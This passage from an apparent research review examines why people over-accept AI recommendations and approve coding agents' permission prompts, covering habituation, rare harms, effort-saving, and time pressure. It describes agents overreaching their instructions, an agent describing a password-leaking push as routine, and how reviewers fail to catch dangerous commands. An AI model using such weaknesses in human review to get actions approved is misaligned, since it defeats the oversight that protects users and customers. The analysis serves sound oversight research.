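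Experience can protect people from bad advice. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had made up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
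|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists didn't lose accuracy when the suggestions were right, which suggests that they were better at recognising wrong suggestions rather than more sceptical of all of them. They still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. All the radiologists saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much seeing these contributed to their errors.

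### Thinking of oneself as an expert

Feeling like an expert may affect acceptance separately from being one. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this in an experiment on abstention, in which an AI declines to give advice on some decisions. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of 455. The 115 who rated their own financial skill highest counted as perceived experts, with or without a professional qualification.

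Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Every decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, read advice written by the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could then switch. They received no feedback on whether their choices were right.

One group received advice on all eight decisions. The other group received none on two decisions, chosen at random from the third to the sixth, and was told in the instructions that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended that everyone switch to a good option they hadn't chosen. The table shows how often they switched.

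| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups. The small drop among everyone else could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy on their first answers did not predict whether they responded to abstention, so the difference seems to depend on how skilled they thought they were.

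Perceived experts accepted 38.2% of recommendations, but many who rejected the advice had already chosen one of the two good options and would have gained nothing by switching. A fairer comparison uses only decisions on which their first choice was poor. Before the AI first abstained, perceived experts in the two groups accepted advice on these decisions at similar rates, 57% with constant advice and 61% with abstention. Afterwards the rates were 41% and 67%. Abstention appears mainly to have prevented a decline, although this comparison is based on only 182 answers.

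The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. Perceived experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that lower effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the difference in acceptance, which was about 15 points.

In the group that always received advice, on the two decisions where the AI would otherwise have abstained, it recommended the second good option even to people who had already chosen the first. A confident person might take that for a mistake and trust the AI less. But perceived experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later. Lost trust is therefore a less likely explanation, though the experiment didn't vary disagreement separately.

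All the advice in this experiment was sound, so it can't show whether abstention would also make confident people accept more bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, overriding it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Someone who overrode at random would introduce three errors for every one they corrected. If the participants' ratio was only a little above two, they told good advice from bad only slightly better than chance.

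### A track record with the system

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code who signed up after 19 September 2025. Under full automatic approval, the agent works without asking for permission. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
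| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the agent, intervening when something needs correcting. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that experienced users give the agent more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only about four interruptions per 100 turns.

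Interruptions would increase somewhat even if users were no more watchful. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while one who has turned off the prompts has to interrupt. In a turn with ten commands, the user who sees the prompts has ten chances to refuse. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns.

Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32% of cases, users were supplying corrections or missing technical context. In 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories don't show how many.

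The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. To reach 750 sessions between signing up and the study's publication in February 2026, someone had to average about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that many. Anthropic also suggests that some people may have taken time to change Claude Code's default setting, which asks for approval, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more interruptions.

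Data from Anthropic's staff fit the idea of earned trust better. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the success rate is weaker evidence than an independently checked one would be.

### Earned trust or less care

A higher approval rate fits either explanation. If the agent improves so that 2 requests in 1,000 are harmful instead of 20, a sensible reviewer should approve more readily. In the calculation below, the reviewer has the same sensitivity as Reviewer A in the earlier example (a d′ of 2.8), and one approved harmful action is again as bad as 100 needless refusals.

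The reviewer compares how likely a harmful request is to give a certain impression of risk with how likely a harmless request is to give it. The best policy is to reject the request when this likelihood ratio exceeds

(harmless requests / harmful requests) × (1 / 100)

| | 20 harmful in 1,000 | 2 harmful in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio needed to reject | 0.49 | 4.99 |
| Catch rate | 95% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 12% | 2.4% |
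| Approval rate | 86% | 97.5% |
| Harmful actions approved per 1,000 requests | about 1 | about 0.4 |

The reviewer's catch rate drops by 15 points even though they examine each request as well as before, so a lower catch rate alone does not show carelessness. If the reviewer had stopped reading closely and d′ had fallen to 1.5, the catch rate at the same false rejection rate would be about 31%.

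Researchers would have to measure the same users' d′ with planted requests over several months to tell these cases apart. Anthropic has planted dangerous commands within single sessions and found that people caught fewer of them as the prompts accumulated, but the same decline may not occur over months of use.

Even a fall in d′, the measure of how well users tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, would not prove that they approve out of habit, because reading less can also be a reasonable response to an agent that rarely makes mistakes. It would help to know whether users start reading again when they have a reason to, such as when a new version of the agent makes more errors or the work moves from a disposable test copy to a live customer database. Users whose trust depends on evidence should then check more, while those who approve out of habit would continue as before.

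The available data are mixed. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts, so they haven't stopped exercising judgement altogether, though people can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. The standing permissions that users grant are harder to explain by experience. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered any Python or Node.js (JavaScript) program. Such a program can do almost anything the user can, so a good record with routine scripts is poor evidence that every such program is safe to allow.

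### A routine request with one difference

People sometimes notice that a case is unusual. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compares cases that resemble an AI's training data with cases that don't. In two tasks about predicting whether defendants would reoffend, people agreed with the AI much more often on the typical cases, where AI usually performs better. They didn't agree more often on typical cases when guessing professions from biographies, possibly because some of the unusual biographies were too short to judge. A case that is unusual for the AI may look ordinary to a person, or vice versa.

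A case that resembles a familiar one but differs in a decisive detail is more dangerous. Medical researchers create such cases to study availability bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes easily to mind. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, researchers first directed young doctors' attention to either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, then gave them cases that looked like these diseases but had other causes.

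The evidence that recent exposure misleads doctors is mixed. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, researchers tried to induce this error, known as availability bias, in 117 hospital residents and found no significant effect. The residents also reached correct diagnoses faster than wrong ones (115 seconds compared with 129), which is consistent with quick recognition often being sound. A 2012 study of pathologists, *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, detected availability bias in about a third of the diagnostic errors where it could have occurred. The share was similar for junior residents (31%), senior residents (35%) and more experienced pathologists (32%), but these figures are based on only about one such error per person.

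All three kinds of familiarity can support the wrong answer. Suppose a programmer's agent has finished a change and asks to run `git push origin main`, which uploads the code to a shared repository. "Origin" is a nickname for the repository's address. In all 200 pushes she has approved, it referred to her company's private repository. This project began as a copy of a public one, so "origin" now refers to a repository that anyone can read. The code contains a customer's password, but the agent describes the action as "Push the latest changes to the team repository".

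She recognises the command and would have done the same, so she has little reason to look further. She knows that passwords must not go into public repositories, and she could see the address "origin" points to in seconds with `git remote -v`. But she is sure she already knows what "origin" means, so it doesn't occur to her to check.

The agent's record also seems to support her, but only weakly. Even if all 200 earlier pushes were harmless, that result is statistically compatible with up to about 1.5% of pushes being harmful. Those pushes also went to a private address, so they are weak evidence of what happens when the address is public.

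Anthropic gives the same reason for having its automatic reviewer check where a push is going. A command can be routine or a leak depending on the destination, but the programmer sees identical text either way. If she relies on the prompt alone, she can't tell the two apart, and her d′ for this kind of leak is zero.

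## Why do people stop reading repeated approval requests?

After approving 200 harmless pushes, a programmer may approve the next one without reading it. This decline in scrutiny as a reviewer handles many requests is called approval fatigue. The term doesn't explain why the decline happens, and a reviewer who isn't tired may stop reading too.

There are three main explanations. Habituation means people respond less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence. The low-prevalence effect means people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Economy of effort means people choose to direct their attention elsewhere because nearly every request is harmless. All three can operate at once, but they lead to different predictions.

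| Explanation | What makes people miss more | What should make them read again |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Many requests that look alike | A break, or a request that looks different |
| Low-prevalence effect | Few harmful requests among the harmless ones | More frequent harmful requests, even if they all look alike |
| Economy of effort | Little expected damage per request | Higher stakes, or requests that take less work to check |

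### Habituation to security warnings

The best evidence for habituation comes from research on computer security warnings that predates AI agents. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed people warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning. People could hardly conclude from one harmless warning that warnings don't matter, so the early drop suggests an automatic process. But the brain responds less to most pictures it has seen before, and a weaker response doesn't prove that someone will ignore the warning.

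Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, therefore also measured what people did. They asked 102 students at a US university to download and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks on their own Android phones. Before each download, the app store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as recording from the microphone at any time. The students had passed a quiz on these rules, and the researchers warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

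Each student saw about five permission warnings a day, and about 37% of all the warnings contained a forbidden permission. The warning always looked the same for one randomly chosen group, while its appearance kept changing for the other, for example with a new colour or animation.

| | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
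| Warning changed its appearance | 87% | 76% |

Both groups had the same chance to learn that installing a risky app did no visible harm, so the 21-point difference at the end is good evidence of habituation to the warning's appearance. The smaller decline in the second group is harder to interpret, because those students may also have got used to the changing designs or noticed that nobody enforced the rules.

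In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning cut the odds of rejecting a risky app by only about 2.7%. Over 71 warnings, the average number per student, the chance of rejection fell from about 89% to 54%. Anthropic says a programmer can see dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, so a programmer can reach 71 in one day.

Rest seems to restore some attention to warnings. In a separate experiment using brain scans and eye tracking, Vance and colleagues found that attention to warnings fell over a five-day week but partly recovered from one day to the next. In the app store, a break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of rejecting a risky app, although the estimate was imprecise. This recovery suggests that attention fades at least partly through repetition, because a reviewer who had decided that warnings were pointless would have no reason to change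 their mind after a break.

Habituation can also keep people from noticing that a message has changed. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that showed people the same message many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed immediately. In a 2014 follow-up, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

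Habituation to ordinary notifications can carry over to security warnings, even when people know the difference between the two. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on this effect, two of them in the field. A programmer who dismisses update notices and chat alerts all morning may therefore already be partly habituated when the first permission prompt of the day appears.

### When harmful requests are rare

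Airport screeners look at a different bag every time, so they have no repeated image to get used to. They can still miss weapons because almost no bag contains one. Visual search researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. People who expect to find nothing need stronger evidence before they report a target, and they tend to stop looking sooner. Clinical alerts create similar conditions if most of them don't matter for the patient.

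A reviewer can sensibly require stronger evidence before rejecting a request when harmful requests are rarer. In the earlier calculation, the best catch rate fell from 95% to 80% when they became ten times rarer. Stopping the search sooner does more damage because the reviewer then has less evidence about each request, so d′ falls as well.

To test this with permission prompts, researchers would have to give similar groups of reviewers harmful requests at different rates, such as 1 in 10 and 1 in 500. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* provides the nearest comparison. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. One group decided on all 18 of the assistant's actions. Another decided on only 10, because an AI model had already allowed the other 8. Both groups saw the same 7 overreaching actions,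 which made up 39% of the requests in the first group and 70% in the second.

If rarity had caused the misses, the second group should have caught more. It caught slightly fewer, 54% compared with 60%. This is weak evidence against the low-prevalence effect, because overreach was common in both groups and people had little time to learn how common it was. The second group may also have relied on the model to remove the worst requests.

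### Saving effort on purpose

A reviewer can also stop reading because reading isn't worth the time. Suppose that reading a request carefully takes 15 seconds longer than glancing at it, and raises the chance of catching a harmful one from 10% to 75%. Over 1,000 requests, careful reading adds just over four hours. If 20 of the requests are harmful, it stops 13 more harmful actions, or one for every 19 extra minutes of reading. If only one is harmful, it stops 0.65 more on average, or one for every 6.4 extra hours.

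Spending 6.4 hours reading requests makes no sense to protect a scratch file, but it would be well worth it to keep customer records from leaking. The programmer, who loses the hours, may disagree, because customers suffer most of the harm from a leak. Skipping the reading can therefore be reasonable for the programmer but bad for everyone else.

People who turn prompts off are the clearest example of saving effort, because they do it by choice rather than habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports it analysed. Some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. About 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a shell command.

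*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. It compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. In its model, each request uses up some attention and makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one automatically, so the system that sends more requests can be less safe. The results come from a model and not from observing human reviewers, so they show only what follows if attention works this way.

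### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest experiment on permission prompts in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 people for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded the participant's answer.

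The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which judges whether an action is safe to run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers rejected 6 it allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
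|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With so many testers, chance can't explain a gap this large. The testers' 13.6% is consistent with a long-run rate between about 12% and 16%. The figure is a much less certain guide to ordinary work.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product in a post announcing that automated checks would become the default. Clearly dangerous commands are also the cases that a classifier built to block them should handle well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic also conceded in that post that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

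The testers had little to lose, because they were not working on their own code and would not have suffered if the test environment had been destroyed. Economy of effort predicts that people in this position will approve requests without reading them. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful, but they had no reason to think the evaluation was about their approvals.

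It is also unclear how many of the testers would have recognised the danger if they had read the prompt. The post calls them professional testers, while Anthropic's accompanying chart calls them developers. Asking similar people directly whether the same commands were dangerous would have shown whether the problem was not reading the prompt or not understanding it.

### Whether the testers became less careful

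Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people and don't measure whether any one person's attention faded.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Even if it did, a tester whose session ended after 30 prompts could not appear in the late group. People who answer prompts quickly probably get through more of them, and they may have been less careful from the start. Suppose 60% of the testers are careful and catch 25% of dangerous commands throughout, while the other 40% are hurried and catch 5%. Together they catch 17%. If only hurried testers reach 50 prompts, the late rate is 5%, even though no tester has become less careful.

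The post also gives no false rejection rate for the testers. Suppose they rejected 3% of harmless requests early on, so their d′ was about 0.9. If they still rejected 3% late in the session, d′ had fallen to about 0.2, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they rejected 0.5%, d′ was still about 0.9, and they had only become more willing to accept requests. If they read fewer requests but with the same care, the late false rejection rate would be about 0.9%.

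A decline during the session would explain few of the misses. If all the testers had caught 17% of the commands, they would have rejected 179 instead of 143 and still approved 874. The miss rate was already high early on. The testers may have brought habits from earlier work with coding agents, cared little about the test environment, or failed to understand the commands.

People did much better in two other experiments.

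| Study | Participants | Harmful share of requests | What they knew | Harmful requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance and colleagues, unchanging warning | 55 students | about 37% | Exactly which permissions to refuse | 87%, falling to 55% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 39% | The tasks they had given the assistant | 60% |
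| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one request per session | Only that someone was evaluating them | 13.6% |

The catch rate was lowest where harmful requests were rarest, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. But the participants also differed in what they knew and how easily they could understand the requests. The 34 people in the second row read descriptions in plain language and spent about eight seconds on each. They approved 94% of the actions their tasks required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

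The participants caught some harmful requests far more often than others. Only 7 of the 34 let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. A catch rate depends heavily on which harmful requests the researchers choose, and Anthropic's testers may have faced harder ones.

The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own projects, but it is good evidence that showing someone a dangerous command doesn't ensure they will stop it.

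### The same reviewers over seven months

To find out whether individuals become less careful, researchers need to follow the same people over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Habituation at the Gate* using pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes that a reviewer can approve. They analysed 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public projects. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

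| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

About 52% of the reviewers came to approve more often, and 28% less often. Comments on specific lines of code also fell, from 1.01 per review in each person's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the best explanation, because people who had only come to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before.

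The number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully people review, though. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on, so more approvals would bring fewer comments even if everyone read just as closely. The longer delay isn't evidence of slower reading either, because it includes the time a pull request spent waiting.

In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of the agents' requests rose. This also suggests that reviewers weren't losing attention in general, since people who were tired of reviewing should have become more lenient with both. Their experience with agents seems to have changed how they treated agents' code, but the study didn't measure whether that code improved, so it can't show whether they were right to approve more of it.

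The comparison between pull requests and permission prompts is also limited because a pull request can wait until the reviewer has time, whereas a prompt usually holds up work that the programmer wants finished.

### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts reflexively, and says they scrutinise plans more often.

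The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading requests, because Reviewers A and B had the same approval rate but very different catch rates. If far fewer than 3% of requests are harmful, many of the refusals probably have nothing to do with danger. The rate was 93% in the earlier post, and either a better agent or less careful users would raise it. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the two figures cover comparable users and requests.

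Closer reading is only one possible reason that users reject plans more often than permission prompts. A plan contains many decisions, and a user who dislikes any of them may reject the whole plan. Suppose each decision has a 3% chance of being unwanted, the same as a single permission request. About 39% of plans with 16 independent decisions would then contain at least one unwanted decision. Users could reject all of those plans even if they read each decision no more carefully than a prompt.

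People also reject plans in order to steer the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports why 203 developers who use coding agents step in while an agent is working. About 65% did so because the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Plans reveal misunderstandings and poor approaches, so even people who pay no special attention to safety will probably reject them more often.

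*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative approval requests, and prompts that show a bare command on one line as the least informative. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, prompts show commands rather than what the commands will do to the user's files.

Habituation could still contribute, because plans come up less often than prompts and each one contains new text, so people should get used to them more slowly. Anthropic could separate these explanations by putting the same harmful step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others. Without that comparison, the 39% shows that people are willing to say no to an agent, but not that they would catch dangerous actions more often in a plan than in a prompt.

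### What practitioners say about their own approvals

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, half of them working in Sweden, and used the answers to design an online survey. Of the 115 practitioners who completed the survey, 107 answered the questions about permissions. All were unpaid volunteers who had used AI agents, and the researchers recruited them mainly through professional contacts and social media.

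A third of the respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The same share said they skim requests, and 20.6% approve them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another sometimes skips the prompts altogether, because clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. The first interviewee may have become habituated to the requests or judged that they were safe, while the second was saving effort.

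Deadlines gave people another reason not to read. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Another, with three hours left to finish a job, would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. Someone facing a deadline may still notice that a request is unusual but decide that checking it would take too long.

The survey also supports the idea that people save their attention for requests that matter. About 77% said that they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. About 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where mistakes do less damage. This is a sensible policy, but people can follow it only if they notice which requests are dangerous or unexpected.

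People are probably less careful than they report. In the same survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues think the survey probably also underestimates the share of people who have become less careful.

A survey of developers by Wu and colleagues in August and September 2026 was less reassuring. About 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or outside services, so people took somewhat more care where the risk was plainer. But developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others for six of the seven types of action, although economy of effort predicts that they would read most closely.

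Developers who knew about the dangers didn't read requests more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that reading horror stories about agents had made them more cautious, so awareness may help some people. The survey can't show whether it does, because each developer answered only once.

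Developers who reviewed code carefully often didn't take the same care with approval requests. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Many of the careful code reviewers evidently had the skill and patience to check an agent's work, but used them on the code and not on the commands the agent ran to produce it.

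## Does time pressure make people accept more recommendations?

Some practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they approved requests without reading them when a deadline was close. In experiments, people in a hurry often give an AI's advice more weight, but some researchers found no clear change, and in one experiment people followed the advice less when they had less time for the final decision.

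People under time pressure may give advice more weight without accepting more recommendations overall. They judge less accurately, so they may reject more of the correct recommendations as well as accept more of the wrong ones.

### A judgement as accumulating evidence

Psychologists often describe the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough for one of two answers. The model represents the reviewer's leaning as a point on a line from 0 (reject) to *a* (accept). Each detail the reviewer notices moves the point up or down, and the reviewer answers when it reaches either end.

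The result depends on three quantities. The drift, v, is the average direction and speed of the movement, and it is positive when the evidence favours accepting. The starting point is z, which has nothing to do with the function z in the formula for d′. The length of the line, a, stands for how much evidence the reviewer wants before answering. The point also wobbles at random, so it sometimes reaches the wrong end. With the size of this noise set to 1, the probability of accepting is

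P(accept) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

A reviewer in a hurry settles for less evidence, which lowers *a*. Seeing a recommendation at the outset can move *z* above the midpoint, giving "accept" a head start. The values below are illustrative, not measured from real reviewers. The drift is −1 for a wrong recommendation and +1 for a right one, *a* is 2 for an unhurried reviewer and 1 for a hurried one, and the head start is 0.25.

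| | Unhurried (a = 2) | Hurried (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation accepted, no head start | 12% | 27% |
| Wrong recommendation accepted, head start | 21% | 54% |
| Right recommendation accepted, no head start | 88% | 73% |
| Right recommendation accepted, head start | 94% | 90% |

Time pressure increases wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally when reviewers start out leaning toward neither choice. When they start out closer to accepting, most of the added errors are acceptances of wrong recommendations, because they have less time to notice evidence against them. In signal detection terms, time pressure cuts d′, the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, by about half in both cases, from roughly 2.3 to 1.2. When reviewers start out closer to accepting, it also doubles c, the general tendency to accept, from about 0.35 to 0.7.

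Whether total acceptance rises also depends on the head start. Suppose 80% of the recommendations are right. Without a head start, a reviewer accepts 73% of them when unhurried but only 64% when hurried, because hurrying leads them to reject more right recommendations than it leads them to accept wrong ones. With the head start, acceptance rises from 79% to 83%. The share of correct decisions falls in both cases, from 88% to 73% without the head start and from 91% to 81% with it. That 81% is barely better than the 80% a reviewer would get by accepting everything.

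A head start toward "accept" can be reasonable. With these values, 0.25 is the right size for a reviewer who believes the system is correct 62% of the time and minds both kinds of error equally. For a system that is correct 80% of the time, the right size is about 0.69. But a hurried reviewer's midpoint is only 0.5 from "accept", so a head start of 0.69 would make that reviewer accept before looking at anything.

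The numbers in the table are based on the assumption that hurrying doesn't change the size of the head start. If the head start shrank in proportion to a, hurried reviewers would accept 39% of wrong recommendations instead of 54%.

Psychologists who study anchoring give a similar account. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) summarises their view that people start from the first answer they see, adjust away from it with effort, and may stop adjusting too soon when time is short. The evidence for this is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite two studies from 2022. In one, people who predicted students' performance with an AI's help had more trouble moving away from its prediction when time was limited. The other, on consumers' price judgements, found no significant effect of time pressure on anchoring.

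### When leaning on the aid pays off

In an experiment with a simulated drone, people relied more on an automated aid when they had less time. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) varied the aid's reliability and the time participants had to detect targets. The extra reliance improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable but hurt it when the aid was unreliable.

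The improvement was possible because people with plenty of time had underused the reliable aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) summarises related work by Rice and Keller, in which unhurried operators tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, operators tended to comply with the aid and did as well as it or better.

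The 2013 experiment varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when they were easy to find. The accumulation model may explain why. Suppose the aid correctly reports a well-hidden target but the picture looks empty, so what the person sees is weak evidence against the report (v = −0.5). With the same head start as before, an unhurried person accepts the report 39% of the time and a hurried one 65%, because more time lets the person gather more misleading evidence. When a target is easy to see, the evidence favours the right answer, so cutting the search short only reduces accuracy.

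Whether a hurried person should rely more on an aid depends on how often the aid is right when the two disagree, not just on the aid's overall reliability. Suppose there are two possible answers, the aid is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the person's. A person who is right 90% of the time disagrees with the aid in 26 cases out of 100, and the aid is right in 8 of those (31%). If hurrying lowers the person's accuracy to 70%, they disagree in 38 cases and the aid is right in 24 (63%). When they disagree, this person should therefore follow the aid only when hurried.

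Using an aid more often also does not necessarily mean thinking less about its answers. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants plan missile strikes by matching missiles to missions. Under time pressure, participants used the automation more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how participants solved the problem.

### Seeing the recommendation before or after judging

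Reviewers can see the AI's answer before forming their own (recommendation-first) or only afterwards (judgement-first). Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders in online experiments where US participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules for choosing a medicine. The screen showed all the necessary information, so participants needed no medical knowledge, but each case usually took most of a minute to solve.

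The researchers simulated an AI that recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best but still effective medicine 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Each recommendation came with a short explanation. Participants earned half a mark for choosing a second-best medicine. The researchers counted it as overreliance when a participant gave the same answer as the AI and that answer was wrong or second-best.

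In the experiment with 316 participants, each person worked for 20 minutes with or without timers. One timer counted down the session, and the other showed the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. In the judgement-first order, participants had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider after seeing the AI's answer. The timer turned red when the recommended time ran out, but people could continue.

| | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Score, no timers | Score, timers |
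|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 86 | 44 | 66% | 51% |
| Recommendation-first | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 | 77% | 74% |
| Judgement-first | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 | 79% | 76% |

Overreliance on recommendation-first advice rose by a statistically significant 18 percentage points (p = 0.008), but the score fell by only 3 points. The AI gave a flawed recommendation in about 40% of puzzles, so an 18-point rise means about 7 more flawed answers per 100 puzzles. If most of these were second-best medicines, which lost half a mark each, the score would fall by about 3.5 points, close to the observed drop. Klein's fire commanders also took workable options when time was short, so some of this overreliance may have been sensible.

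The timers hurt people without an AI far more, lowering their score by 15 points. Overreliance rose, but hurried participants still did much better with the recommendation than without it.

The experiment is weaker evidence that order changes the effect of time pressure. Recommendation-first participants overrelied significantly more than judgement-first ones with timers, and the difference was small without them. Timers increased overreliance by 18 points in the recommendation-first group and 8 points in the judgement-first group. The difference between these increases is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way (calculated from the published standard errors), so time pressure may have affected both groups equally.

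In the other experiment, each of the 159 participants worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers in every second block. Overreliance on recommendation-first advice rose only from 51% to 56% with timers, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13). This need not contradict the larger experiment, because participants kept hurrying after the timers disappeared. In the blocks without timers, they spent an average of 48 seconds on a recommendation-first puzzle, compared with 76 seconds for people in the larger experiment who never saw a timer. Comparing blocks with and without timers would therefore understate the effect of time pressure.

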